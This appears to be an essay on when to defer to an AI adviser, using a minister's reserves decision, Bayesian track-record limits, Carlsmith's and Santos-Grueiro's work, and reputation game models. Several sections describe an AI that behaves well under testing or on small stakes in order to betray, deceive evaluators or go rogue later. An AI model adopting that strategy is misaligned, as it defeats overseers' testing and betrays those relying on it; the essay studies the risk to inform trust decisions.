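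### Lange on deference to AI systems

Lange applies this debate to what he calls *artificial epistemic authorities*, AI systems that play much the same role as human authorities. In his view, a system can qualify by being reliable and better placed than its users to know, even if it has no beliefs or intention to communicate. *AI preemptionism* is the view that users should let such a system's outputs replace their own reasons. Lange finds this attractive for narrow applications, where some systems avoid human fatigue and inconsistency, but he thinks the usual objections to preemption apply even more strongly to AI.

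Users who see a system succeed repeatedly may wrongly assume that it has already considered their reasons. An AI system may also give no warning sign, such as the hesitation or self-contradiction a human expert might show. A doctor who defers to an unexplained diagnosis gives up her own reasons and gets none in return. Lange also worries that experts who always defer will lose their skills. In the worked example, a minister whose accuracy fell from 70% to 50% through lack of practice could no longer learn anything from disagreeing with her adviser, and her own judgement would be of little use if she stopped deferring to it.

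Lange therefore proposes a total evidence view, on which a system's output is a contributory reason. In practice, users should withhold or revisit their deference in any of four situations:

- Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system.
- Reliability undermining: there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- Conflicting authority: a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
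- Novel evidence: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, they should defer. Lange thinks few current systems meet his standards for an artificial epistemic authority, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

This rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests. If the minister and the adviser have looked at the same facts and reached different conclusions, none of the four grounds may apply, in which case the rule requires her to defer. Lange wants users to keep their own reasons in mind, but his rule doesn't require her to be less confident than she would have been if the adviser had agreed with her.

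In the reserves case, domain mismatch is the most promising ground for not deferring. The adviser's record covers auctions, tax receipts and cash holdings, and how far that record extends to a currency crisis is a separate question. But suppose the ministry had also tested the adviser on past crises and the adviser had done well. Under Lange's rule, the minister should then defer if there is no sign of bias, no comparable authority can respond in time, and she knows nothing that the adviser has overlooked.

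None of the four grounds directly concerns the adviser's aims. Lange could reply that evidence of a hidden aim would be evidence of systematic bias and so fall under reliability undermining. That seems right, but under his rule the user should defer unless such evidence has turned up, and a conditionally loyal adviser may produce none before the decision that matters most.

Lange thinks AI systems' freedom from social and economic pressure could reduce conflicts of interest. But the companies that build these systems do face economic pressure, and Lange himself mentions market pressure to release products quickly and cheaply. If a company had adjusted the adviser to get its contract renewed every two years, the adviser might favour policies that look successful until the renewal date, even though it has no use for money. The minister can ask a human adviser to declare his shareholdings, but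 she may not know which interests to ask an AI adviser about, and evidence about its aims is hard to get. So an AI adviser may well have fewer of the familiar conflicts of interest without having fewer conflicts overall.

### Authorities who are able but not prepared to help

Jäger's requirement that an authority be "able, and prepared" to help comes from the fullest of several definitions he compares. Under the simplest definition, someone is an authority for a layperson if the layperson believes she is in a substantially better position to gain knowledge, or some other epistemic good, in a given field. A stricter definition adds that this belief must be true, but neither requires the authority to be willing to help.

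Lange adopts the fullest definition and paraphrases its requirement as "capable and willing". But most of his argument that AI systems meet this requirement is about capability, such as their ability to find patterns that no human could. He also says many already give helpful and reliable advice, which is some evidence of willingness, though only in the situations where they have given it.

The track-record argument also requires the authority to be willing to report their judgement honestly. Raz compares his own judgement with the authority's, but a layperson usually learns that judgement from what the authority says, which can differ from what the authority thinks. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey uses this possibility against preemption. One of her cases, as Hexsel describes it, involves a gynaecologist who used his expertise to assault patients over thirty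 years. Suppose that he assures a worried patient that a procedure is standard practice. He knows far more about such procedures than she does, so Lackey argues that a preemptionist would have to tell the patient to set aside her own reasons for doubt.

Hexsel answers that preemption applies to what an authority believes, and this doctor doesn't believe what he is saying. The patient can also see, without any medical knowledge, that an honest doctor and a predator would both call the procedure standard. His statement by itself therefore gives her no reason to think that he isn't assaulting her.

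This is a good defence of preemption in principle, but it makes preemption much harder to use. Before deferring, the layperson needs reason to think that the authority is saying what it believes. The patient can judge by the doctor's behaviour, which has already alarmed her. The minister has seen no sign that anything is wrong, but she wouldn't expect to see one even if her adviser were dishonest, provided it was careful.

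Keren also argues for preemption on the grounds that trusting a speaker means lowering one's guard, and that people who still weigh their own reasons are taking precautions against being misled. Jäger replies that this shows what full trust would involve but not that it is rational, and that a person can lower her guard partway. If Keren is right, a minister who lets an adviser's judgement replace her own has given up one of her protections against an adviser that isn't prepared to help her.

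### When errors are chosen

In the worked example, the adviser's errors were accidents. Now suppose that, with probability *s*, the adviser wants the reserves spent and would recommend the defence whatever it believed. Otherwise it reports its honest opinion. Its competence is the same as before. Overall, it recommends the defence with probability 0.9 + 0.1*s* if the defence will succeed, and 0.1 + 0.9*s* if it will fail.

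When *s* is zero, the recommendation is nine times as likely if the defence will succeed as if it will fail. When *s* is one tenth, it is only about 4.8 times as likely, so if the minister sets her own opinion aside, her confidence that the defence will succeed should fall from 90% to about 83%. When *s* is one third, the ratio is 7/3, the same as for her own judgement, so if she expects the defence to fail, the two opinions cancel out. For any larger *s*, she should follow her own. When *s* is 1, she learns nothing from the recommendation, just as the patient learns nothing from his doctor's assurance.

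If an adviser chooses its errors, they also needn't be independent of the minister's. Suppose that the adviser always knows the right answer but confirms her mistake on a third of the questions she gets wrong, because she is unlikely to query an answer she already accepts. The adviser is still right 90% of the time and she is still right 70% of the time. But they now agree on 80% of questions, and on one in eight of those they are both wrong.

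| How the adviser's errors arise | Chance that it is right when they agree | Chance that it is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| By accident, independently of hers | 95% | 79% |
| By accident, after using all her reasons | 90% | 90% |
| By choice, only where she is already wrong | 87.5% | 100% |

The minister should be more confident when this last adviser contradicts her than when it agrees. She couldn't learn this from the two accuracy rates, because they are the same in every row.

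Accuracy rates also count every decision equally. Suppose the minister faces 100 decisions, and a mistake would cost her £1 million on each of ninety of them and £100 million on each of the other ten. If she decided them all herself and was wrong at random 30% of the time, she would lose £327 million on average. Following an adviser that was wrong at random 10% of the time would cost her £109 million on average. An adviser that was wrong on only the ten large decisions would also be right 90% of the time, but following it would cost her £1 billion.

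The minister would do better to follow this adviser on the small decisions and ignore it on the large ones. Her average loss would then be £300 million, and she would be right 97% of the time. Raz's argument rules out such an improvement only if the adviser is more accurate than she is on the large decisions as well as overall. A defender of Raz could fairly say that the large decisions are a separate range of cases, in which this adviser is not an authority. But the minister can separate them only if she knows the adviser's goals or has seen it fail on a large decision, and its record will be perfect if she has faced only small decisions so far.

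## What does a record of accuracy show about a high-stakes case?

Suppose the minister's adviser had made 1,000 routine recommendations, and her staff had checked them all and found no mistakes, which is a better record than it actually has. This would show that the adviser rarely makes mistakes on such questions, and we could calculate roughly how rarely. It wouldn't show that the adviser never makes them, since one that erred once in 5,000 answers would have an 82% chance of producing the same record.

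### The rule of three

If the adviser has the same chance *p* of a mistake on every question, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting *n* questions right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 questions, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. After *n* correct answers and no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, where 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20.

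*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that a 95% bound means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. People easily misread this as a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, but that claim also needs a *prior*, the probabilities someone assigned before seeing the record. For example, a minister who began by thinking every error rate equally likely would now put the chance of a mistake on the next question at 1 in 1,002.

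Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody suffered during a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The minister should ask how thoroughly her own staff looked for mistakes, because they will have counted as successes any mistakes they couldn't recognise.

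A perfect record can also be too short to show that a system is reliable enough for a high-stakes use. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

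### Why the next case has to resemble the earlier ones

The rule of three applies to the next question only if that question comes from the same mix as the earlier ones and the adviser's chance of a mistake has stayed the same. In drug safety, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the bound covers the patient population studied, and researchers can also calculate it for subgroups such as an age group. If 40 of the minister's 1,000 questions concerned sums above £1 billion, the bound for those questions is 3/40, or 7.5%. If none concerned a currency crisis, *n* is zero for such questions and the record sets no bound for them.

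Rare decisions break the proviso partly because the record may not contain any. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested on a set of trips with very little snow, whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip. If each tested case has a chance *ε* of being the troublesome kind, the chance that *m* cases include at least one is 1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵐ. Suppose that one treasury decision in 10,000 is as grave as the one about the reserves. A record of 1,000 decisions then has less than a 10% chance of containing one that grave. For a 95% chance, the minister would need 30,000 decisions, which would take 150 years at 200 a year.

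Srivastava also proves a limit on how accurate an estimate from such a record can be. Suppose all later cases are of the rare kind, and the minister cannot tell beforehand whether the adviser fails on all of them or none. In the worst case, any estimate of the adviser's later failure rate from these 1,000 decisions will be wrong by at least 23 percentage points on average.

The adviser may also have changed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that tests support a claim about a vehicle's reliability only if the testers used the same version of the software. If the company behind the adviser updated it last month, most of the 1,000 recommendations came from an earlier version, and the minister needs some reason to think that the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

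A decision about the reserves also differs from the routine ones in that the adviser can tell from the question how much money is involved, and its answer may depend on that. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a drug has the same chemical effect whether or not anyone would profit from a patient's death.

### Two advisers with the same record

Suppose the minister considers only two possibilities. Either the adviser is loyal whatever the stakes, or it is conditionally loyal and would betray her over the reserves. Before looking at the record, she gives conditional loyalty a probability of 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19.

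She updates those odds with Bayes's rule by multiplying them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance that a conditionally loyal adviser would have produced the record divided by the chance that a loyal one would have. When little is at stake, both advisers give their best answer. If they are equally competent, they are equally likely to get 1,000 routine questions right, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 19. Another 10,000 correct answers wouldn't change the odds, nor would a few honest mistakes, since both advisers would be equally likely to make them.

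The record is much better at exposing an adviser that slants one answer in ten regardless of the stakes. Such an adviser would have a chance of 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ of getting through 1,000 questions without a wrong answer, which is about 2 in 10⁴⁶. Even 44 correct answers in a row would be a hundred times as likely from an adviser that never slants or errs. Suppose the minister had started with a 10% suspicion of this kind of slanting as well:

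| Kind of adviser | Probability before the record | Chance of 1,000 correct answers | Probability after the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal at any stakes | 85% | 100% | 94.4% |
| Loyal only at low stakes | 5% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Slants one answer in ten at any stakes | 10% | about 2 in 10⁴⁶ | almost 0% |

She now has good reason to be more confident, because her total doubt has fallen from 15% to 5.6%. Nearly all of that drop came from the first fifty answers. The probability of conditional loyalty has risen slightly because the record has ruled out one of the alternatives, but the odds between the two remaining kinds are still 1 to 17.

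Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a formal version of this argument for tests of AI systems. Suppose two hypotheses about a system predict the same behaviour in every situation the testers can observe, but different behaviour elsewhere. The two hypotheses then assign the same probability to any given set of test results, so no method can use the results to tell them apart better than chance, however many the testers collect. The proof allows the system to act on any signal correlated with being tested. In the minister's case, the signal could be the sum of money in the question.

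Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with an imaginary agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. In 1,000 test layouts, visible guardrails always surround the bridge, but in later use they are present only half the time. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. Another depends on the guardrails to find its way and makes mistakes without them. A third takes the safe path where guardrails are dense and a risky shortcut elsewhere, because its goal also includes saving steps. All three can pass the 1,000 tests. Likewise, the minister's record can't rule out either error or betrayal in a crisis.

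Testing is still useful despite the theorem, as Santos-Grueiro says. Tests find faults and establish how a system behaves in the conditions they cover. The theorem also holds only if we have no other grounds for expecting one kind of behaviour outside those conditions. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) similarly concludes that if a system can infer whether someone is testing it, its behaviour alone can't rule out a policy of acting differently when tested.

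### How much doubt is too much

Whether a 5% doubt should stop the minister depends on what she could gain and lose. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman treats trusting someone as a bet. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner telephones Hambros, a London merchant bank, because he needs £200,000 within half an hour or a shipyard in Amsterdam will hold his ship over the weekend. A manager at the bank arranges the payment within minutes, without a contract. The bank risks losing £200,000 for the chance to gain the shipowner's future business.

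Coleman's rule is to place trust if *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *L*/*G*, where *p* is the probability that the other person proves trustworthy, *G* is what the truster gains in that case, and *L* is what he loses otherwise. Suppose that, compared with deciding alone, the minister would gain 10 by following loyal advice about the reserves and lose 1,000 by following disloyal advice. *L*/*G* is then 100, so she should defer only if the odds of loyalty are better than 100 to 1, or equivalently if the probability of disloyalty is below about 1%. At 5%, she would lose 40.5 on average by deferring (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5). The rule assumes that she is indifferent to risk. If she dreads a ruinous loss more than the average suggests, she should require an even lower probability of disloyalty.

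The same 5% is no reason to stop deferring to the adviser on bond auctions. She could therefore reasonably follow it 1,000 times and refuse the next time, even though she had learned nothing that counted against it.

However, a conditionally loyal adviser wouldn't always betray the minister. The reserves might not be enough to tempt it, or its aims might happen to favour the right answer. If she thought that only one conditionally loyal adviser in ten would betray her on this decision, the probability of betrayal would be 0.5%, and deferring would gain her about 5 on average. Whether she should defer therefore depends on how likely the adviser is to be only conditionally loyal and how likely such an adviser is to betray her here, and she can't estimate either from the auctions.

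*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* warns that when testers have seen few failures or none, their conclusions depend heavily on their prior, meaning what they assumed before testing. Its method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from a limited claim, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Of all the priors that fit this claim, it uses the one that leaves the tester least confident after testing. A minister who was 95% confident in her adviser's loyalty and wanted to be equally cautious would have to assign the other 5% to the possibility that the adviser is disloyal in a way no routine decision could expose.

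Coleman observes that the probability of trustworthiness is often the least well known of the three quantities, and that people seek information to move their estimate of it well above or below the critical point. More auctions can't move the minister's estimate that far.

### Carlsmith on leaps that nobody can test

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a more extreme version of this problem the central difficulty in giving advanced AI systems safe motives. He calls it "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test a system on safe inputs, where it couldn't successfully go rogue. At some point they expose it to *dangerous inputs*, where it could, for instance by escaping human control, and they rely on it not to try. They can't directly test whether it will try, because a real test would run the risk they want to rule out, and after a full loss of control they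 couldn't correct the mistake and try again.

Bond auctions are safe inputs in this sense, and the reserves are a dangerous one. The minister has much less to lose than in Carlsmith's worst case, where an AI system takes over the world. But if she loses the reserves, she can't recover them and try again either.

Carlsmith doesn't think such a leap has to be difficult in itself. Engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt, and a system only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. In his view, several problems make the leap difficult for advanced AI. Developers may be unable to judge a system's behaviour even on safe inputs, so they may reward lies they haven't detected. They may fail to produce the behaviour they want, as they still do when users talk models out of their safeguards. They can't collect data about conditions that don't exist yet, and they have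 little insight into how the system reaches its decisions.

The remaining problem is that the system may be working against its developers. They would like to infer that a system trained on one set of situations, and well behaved in a second, will also behave well in a third that they can't safely test. Carlsmith points out that this inference is weaker if the system knows which situations they can test and is trying to gain access to the third set, because it would then behave well in the second set to get there. The likelihood ratio described above would be close to 1. He regards ruling out this sort of deception as conceptually the hardest of the steps he thinks developers need to complete.

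A system that isn't deceiving anyone could still fail. Carlsmith mentions that power may corrupt it, or new options may reveal a weakness in motives that had seemed sound. Like Baier's shopkeeper, a conditionally loyal adviser may fail without having planned to.

### Records that include some high-stakes cases

The likelihood ratio is exactly 1 only if the stakes of every past decision were below the level at which a conditionally loyal adviser would become disloyal. If the adviser has already advised the minister honestly in a crisis when it could have gained by misleading her, its record is stronger evidence of loyalty. Carlsmith likewise accepts that a first safe leap to dangerous inputs can be meaningful evidence about the developers' methods, although each later leap to new dangers is another first try.

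Suppose the adviser gave good advice in a banking crisis two years ago, and that half of conditionally loyal advisers would have betrayed the minister then. The likelihood ratio is one half, and the probability of conditional loyalty falls from 5% to about 2.6%, which is still too high for the reserves. It would fall below 1% only if at least 81% of conditionally loyal advisers would have betrayed her in the earlier crisis.

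Several moderate crises would be as informative as one severe crisis if each gave a conditionally loyal adviser a fresh and independent chance of giving way. But if each such adviser gives way only when the gain exceeds a fixed threshold, one that passed up a gain of 100 in the first crisis will pass up the same gain in the next five. The first crisis rules out every threshold below 100, and further crises of the same size rule out no others. The minister learns more only when the potential gain grows, so the most informative case in her record is the one where the adviser had the most to gain, however many smaller cases it includes.

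She would also have to know that the adviser recognized the opportunity. Even then, it may have passed up a good opportunity because it expected a better one. Carlsmith notes that misaligned AI systems might do this, declining a chance to go rogue because a later one is more likely to succeed.

If no severe crisis has occurred, the minister could try to stage one. Santos-Grueiro proves that a system's behaviour can differ between two kinds of situation only to the extent that it has information about which kind it is in. An adviser that couldn't tell a staged crisis from a real one would have to treat both alike, so its conduct in the staged crisis would be excellent evidence of its conduct in a real one. Carlsmith calls the corresponding test for AI systems a "fake rogue option", and thinks that if it worked in every case, it could do much to solve the whole problem. He worries that a system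 cleverer than its testers will recognise the fake option and wait for a real one. Some situations are also much harder to fake than to recognise as fakes. To stage a run on the currency, the minister would need to supply convincing prices, news and messages from thousands of traders, and the adviser specialises in predicting how those traders behave.

### Is loyalty the simpler disposition?

Someone could accept this argument and still think that a starting probability of 5% is too high. "Give the best advice" is a simpler policy than "give the best advice unless you would gain more than 500 by doing otherwise", and we normally prefer simple hypotheses. For example, nobody who has watched a thousand stones fall takes seriously the idea that the next one will rise. If the minister started from 0.5% for this reason, she should defer.

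An example from Carlsmith supports this reply. Imagine an AI system that has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Throughout its training it has access to a button that would give it more computing power and help it with most tasks, but its developers train it not to press it. They could keep fans of three other teams out of its training, then check that the system leaves the button alone when it first meets them. If it does, and if it isn't trying to mislead anyone, its good behaviour in these new situations is evidence of a general disposition, and there is no special reason to expect it to press the button for a Dolphins fan.

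Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, also complains that people who worry about AI alignment often count a system's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence for their view, but don't count its good behaviour as evidence against it. He thinks current systems' good behaviour has carried over to new situations fairly well, though not perfectly. This bears on the minister's 5% prior because it concerns how such systems tend to generalise. How much it should lower that prior depends on how closely those situations resemble the one she faces.

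The difference between a Dolphins fan and other fans has nothing to do with the button. But a crisis differs from an auction in how much the adviser could gain, and a conditionally loyal adviser responds to exactly that. Carlsmith similarly concedes that dangerous inputs may differ from safe ones in ways that no safe test captures. A closer analogy would be a system that left the button alone when pressing it would gain a little extra computing power, and was then given a button that offered a million times as much.

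The appeal to simplicity is also weaker than it looks, because a very simple motive, such as the shopkeeper's wish for profit, can produce conditional behaviour. Conditional loyalty is a more complex pattern of behaviour than unconditional loyalty, but the motive behind it may be just as simple. The minister can therefore use simplicity to dismiss advisers with an arbitrary switch at 500, but not those that consistently pursue some other aim.

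### The same doubt about human advisers

One objection is that the argument about likelihood ratios applies equally to human advisers. A loyal solicitor and a conditionally loyal one would both produce a record of looking after small sums honestly for twenty years. Yet people leave solicitors with such records in charge of their estates, and it would be strange to call all these people unreasonable. The objection concludes that if human advisers can deserve deference on large matters after serving well on small ones, so can an AI adviser.

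Carlsmith says he can be quite confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, even if Bob has never had one. This seems right, but his confidence can't come just from counting the days on which Bob didn't kill him. He also knows a great deal about people and how they treat their friends, partly from introspection and partly from the long history of other people's conduct. That knowledge gives him a very low prior probability that Bob would kill him, so he only needs Bob's record to contain nothing that raises it.

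The minister could draw on the same kind of knowledge about a human adviser, such as the governor of her central bank. She knows roughly what people in his position are tempted by and afraid of, and how other governors behaved when they could profit from a crisis. None of this is in the governor's own record, and some of it may count against him. If she ended up with a 5% doubt about him too, she shouldn't defer to him on the reserves either. The comparison with human advisers gives her no reason to doubt the AI adviser less unless she has comparable background knowledge about it.

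Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to acquire such knowledge. We understand other people mostly by watching what they do, and experiments on people are slow, costly and limited by ethics. Developers can test an AI system in a vast range of safe situations, vary one detail at a time, and see how changes in training alter its behaviour. He suspects it may not be very hard to reach a point where we would trust an AI system of roughly human ability more than a human to reject an option to take over the world.

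He also expects AI motives to be harder to predict in unfamiliar situations the less they resemble human ones. He adds that matching human trustworthiness might not be enough. We would seriously doubt that we should hand any person the power to take over the world, and the chance of disaster has to be acceptably low in absolute terms. The minister's 1% threshold is a standard of this sort. It follows from what she could gain and lose, so it would be the same for a governor, a solicitor or a machine.

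By the rule of three, she would need to know of about 300 advisers who had faced a comparable temptation, none of whom gave way, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of advisers like hers would betray her over the reserves. They would have to be separate advisers, because if the temptation needed to sway an adviser is fixed, 300 decisions by one adviser tell her about only that adviser. Three hundred copies of one AI system would count for little more than a single adviser, since whatever made one copy loyal or disloyal would probably be present in all of them.

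## When does an adviser with other aims gain by being accurate?

An adviser whose aims conflict with the minister's loses something whenever she follows its good advice. It may still gain overall, because good advice now can persuade her to follow bad advice later, when more is at stake. Economists have worked out when this strategy benefits the adviser. Their results affect what she can learn from a good record, because they predict which disloyal advisers would have spoiled their records before she had to decide about the reserves.

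### Sobel's friend and enemy

The models treat advice as *cheap talk*, meaning that the adviser loses nothing by making a statement and the listener can't verify it before acting. If the two deal with each other only once, the adviser may tell the truth when its preferences are close to the listener's, but when they are too far apart it can only "babble", and its statements carry no information. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published this basic result in 1982, and Morris (1997) summarizes it.

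Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers repeated advice from an adviser who may be a friend, who wants what the principal wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Only the adviser knows which. Since reliability "can only be communicated through actions", an adviser becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. An enemy can do this too, and Sobel describes when an enemy gains by exploiting the resulting reputation. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, apply this to politics, where an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend and partnerships last until someone exploits their reputation.

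### A two-stage example

In a version with only two decisions, the minister asks for advice first about a bond auction, with a stake of 1, and then about the reserves, with a stake of 10. She gains the stake if she follows true advice and loses it if she follows a lie. The enemy's payoffs are the reverse of hers, and both get nothing if she ignores the advice. A friend always tells the truth. After the auction she finds out whether the first recommendation was true, and if it wasn't, she ignores the adviser's recommendation about the reserves.

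An enemy will lie about the reserves, since it will give no advice after that. If it lies about the auction, which comes first, it gains 1 and she stops listening. If it tells the truth about the auction, it loses 1 but can then gain 10 by lying about the reserves, for a net gain of 9 if she follows its advice both times.

The minister should follow the second recommendation if she thinks the adviser is more likely to be a friend than an enemy. If she thinks so from the start, an enemy does best to tell the truth about the auction, as a friend would, so accurate advice at that stage gives her no information about which one she has. If she starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that the adviser is an enemy, she still thinks so when she decides about the reserves. She is right to follow the advice, because her average gain is 2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), but she will lose the reserves four times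 in ten.

Now suppose her starting doubt is 60%. If enemies always told the truth about the auction, her doubt would stay at 60% and she would ignore the advice about the reserves, so an enemy would have given up 1 and gained nothing. If enemies always lied about the auction, a true recommendation would prove the adviser a friend. She would then follow the adviser's recommendation on the reserves, and an enemy could exploit this by telling the truth about the auction. Neither pattern can last, so an enemy has to vary unpredictably between truth and lies about the auction.

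An enemy adviser lies about the auction with probability 1/3. Of every 100 advisers she might be facing, 60 are enemies, and 20 of those reveal themselves by lying about the auction. The other 40 tell the truth, as do the 40 friends, so after accurate advice the probability that she is facing an enemy falls from 60% to 50%. Following and ignoring are then equally good for her, and she follows with probability 0.2. That probability makes the enemy indifferent between lying and telling the truth about the auction, because telling the truth first yields 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, the same as lying first.

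| Her starting doubt | Chance that an enemy lies about the auction | Her doubt after a clean auction | Chance that she follows on the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| 60% | 33% | 50% | 20% |
| 70% | 57% | 50% | 20% |

A clean record can therefore inform her, but only because some enemies lie early, when she is suspicious enough that waiting might not benefit them. If her starting doubt is above 75%, a clean record is no longer informative. So many enemies would have to lie about the auction that she would do better to ignore that recommendation too. An enemy loses nothing by giving true advice that she ignores, so that advice is not evidence of friendship.

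The example also shows why Sobel requires the early information to be valuable as well as accurate. If the auction has a stake of *s*, for any *s* below 5, and her starting doubt is 60%, she follows the advice on the reserves with probability *s*/5. She would therefore follow it 60% of the time if the auction's stake were 3. With no stake in the auction, she would never follow it, because an enemy could give correct advice about the auction without giving anything up.

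These payoffs understate what the minister could lose. On the earlier figures, she should defer only if her doubt is below about 1%, and she started at 5%. If the enemy's payoffs stay the same, the same reasoning implies that it would lie about the auction with probability 81%, and accurate advice about the auction would lower her doubt to 1%. The enemy would lie this often because her strictness gives it little reason to build a reputation that she will probably disregard.

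She would be unwise to count on it. The enemy lies early only if it knows how strict she is. One that expected a clean record to satisfy her would wait, and her doubt should then have stayed at 5%. Even if the enemy has judged her correctly, a clean auction makes deferring only as good as ignoring the advice, so on average she gains nothing from having an adviser on the reserves.

### A longer record

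Adding more decisions doesn't make the early ones more informative. In an example from Salonen and Wiberg, a board, such as a trade union club's, chooses a chairman for each of five periods. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board in every period. An abler one is worth 1 if he pursues the policy the board wants and 0 if he pursues the opposite. The board thinks he has a one in three chance of sharing its preferences, so for a single period it would choose the safe candidate.

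With five periods ahead, the board hires the more able man for the first four. Even if he dislikes the board's policy, he pursues it for three periods. In the fourth, he is as likely to betray the board as not. After a good fourth period, the board rehires him half the time, and he then betrays it in the fifth. Each period, he gets 3 if he holds the post and pursues his own policy, 2 if he holds it and pursues the board's, and 1 if he doesn't hold it. If he pursues his own policy in the third period, he gets 3 and then 1 in each of the last two, a total of 5. If he complies, he gets 2 and can expect 4 more, a total of 6.

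The board's estimate stays at one in three through the first three periods. Only the fourth provides any evidence, and if he behaves well then, the estimate rises to one half. The board is still right to hire him, because it can expect about 4.2 over the five periods, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. Salonen and Wiberg suggest that an attractive post may keep able revolutionaries quiet for a very long time without changing their ideology.

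The board can accept this because a betrayal never leaves it with more than one bad period. The minister would use the same bargain to get good advice on auctions, and it works well for them. But her last period is worth far more than all the others, so a betrayal then would do much more harm.

### Starting with small stakes

People often trust a stranger a little at first and more as time passes. Whether this exposes an enemy depends on how fast the stakes grow. In the two-stage example, an enemy that expects the minister to follow clean advice waits until the second stage to lie only if the second stake is more than twice the first. With stakes of 1 and 1.5, it would gain 1 by lying first and only 0.5 by waiting.

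Over a longer series, an enemy has to weigh what it would gain from a later lie against what it has lost so far by giving honest advice. If the stakes double each time, as in 1, 2, 4 and 8, its earlier losses always add up to one less than the current stake, so it gains exactly 1 overall whenever it lies. If the stakes grow by only half each time, it does best to lie at the very first decision, so honest advice there proves that the adviser is a friend. The minister would reach stakes above 10 at the seventh decision, having risked only 1 to find out. If the big decision came first, an enemy would also reveal itself at once, but the minister would lose the big stake.

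That is a strong argument for raising the stakes gradually, but it assumes that every piece of good advice sets back the enemy's own aims. An adviser with different aims may not care about bond auctions at all. It could then give honest advice about them without hurting its aims, and wait for the largest prize however slowly the stakes grow. The minister also can't make small currency crises come before large ones.

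*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a model in which one of the parties chooses the stakes. Here, however, the receiver's bias is hidden and the adviser's aim is known. The adviser wants the receiver to choose the action that matches the facts, but the receiver may secretly prefer a different one. In one example, a manufacturer recommends retail prices to a shop with aims of its own.

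If the possible conflict is large and the receiver's initial reputation is bad enough, it is best for both sides to start with small stakes and raise them over time. A biased receiver sometimes acts as the adviser wishes to keep the information coming, and the adviser tells the whole truth as long as the receiver has always acted that way. The larger the possible conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow. Both sides prefer to spread the total stakes over as many periods as possible, so the stakes stay very small for a long time and then climb quickly towards the end.

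Atakan and colleagues point out that neither side wants a biased receiver to reveal herself at the start, because the adviser would then stop informing her and both would lose. The rising stakes keep a biased party cooperating. The minister, however, wants to discover whether her adviser is disloyal before the reserves are at risk. She should not apply the same schedule with the roles reversed, because it would reward a disloyal adviser for behaving well until the end.

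### Lies that pass for mistakes

In the two-stage example, the adviser always knows the right answer, so a false recommendation must be deliberate, and a single lie exposes the enemy. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose private information is noisy, such as insiders and financial gurus. Investors then can't be sure whether a wrong forecast was a lie or a mistake, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without being fully found out.

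Because honest advisers also make mistakes, a dishonest one can be hard to detect. Suppose an honest adviser is right 90% of the time, and a dishonest one is equally well informed but reports the opposite of what it believes on one question in five. The dishonest adviser is wrong 26% of the time (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9). If the minister initially sees a 5% chance that the adviser is dishonest, one wrong recommendation raises it to only 12%, and five right ones in a row bring it back to about 5%.

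She would eventually catch this adviser, because it would make about 26 mistakes over 100 decisions, compared with the honest adviser's 10. But it could instead lie on only four of the 100, choosing the decisions where it had most to gain. That would add about three mistakes, and an honest adviser could easily make that many extra through bad luck.

### Honest advisers with a reputation to protect

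Sobel assumes that a friend tells the truth, as do Benabou and Laroque. Morris drops this assumption and finds that a friend may also lie, for the principal's own good. He imagines a social scientist who isn't racist but whose honest recommendation on one issue matches that of many racists. If she gives it, the policy maker will think she is more likely to be racist and will pay less attention to her later advice. She may therefore misreport her view on this issue to remain useful on others.

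A recommendation can make an adviser look more biased even when the policy maker later learns that it was right. Suppose biased advisers always recommend defending the currency, because a defence suits them, while honest advisers recommend it only when their evidence favours it, and that evidence is right 90% of the time. When a defence would succeed, a biased adviser always recommends it, but an honest one does so only nine times in ten. If the policy maker starts with a 10% suspicion of bias, a correct recommendation to defend raises it to about 11%, and an incorrect one raises it to about 53%. An honest adviser that cares about its future influence therefore has a reason to keep quiet whether the recommendation would prove right or wrong.

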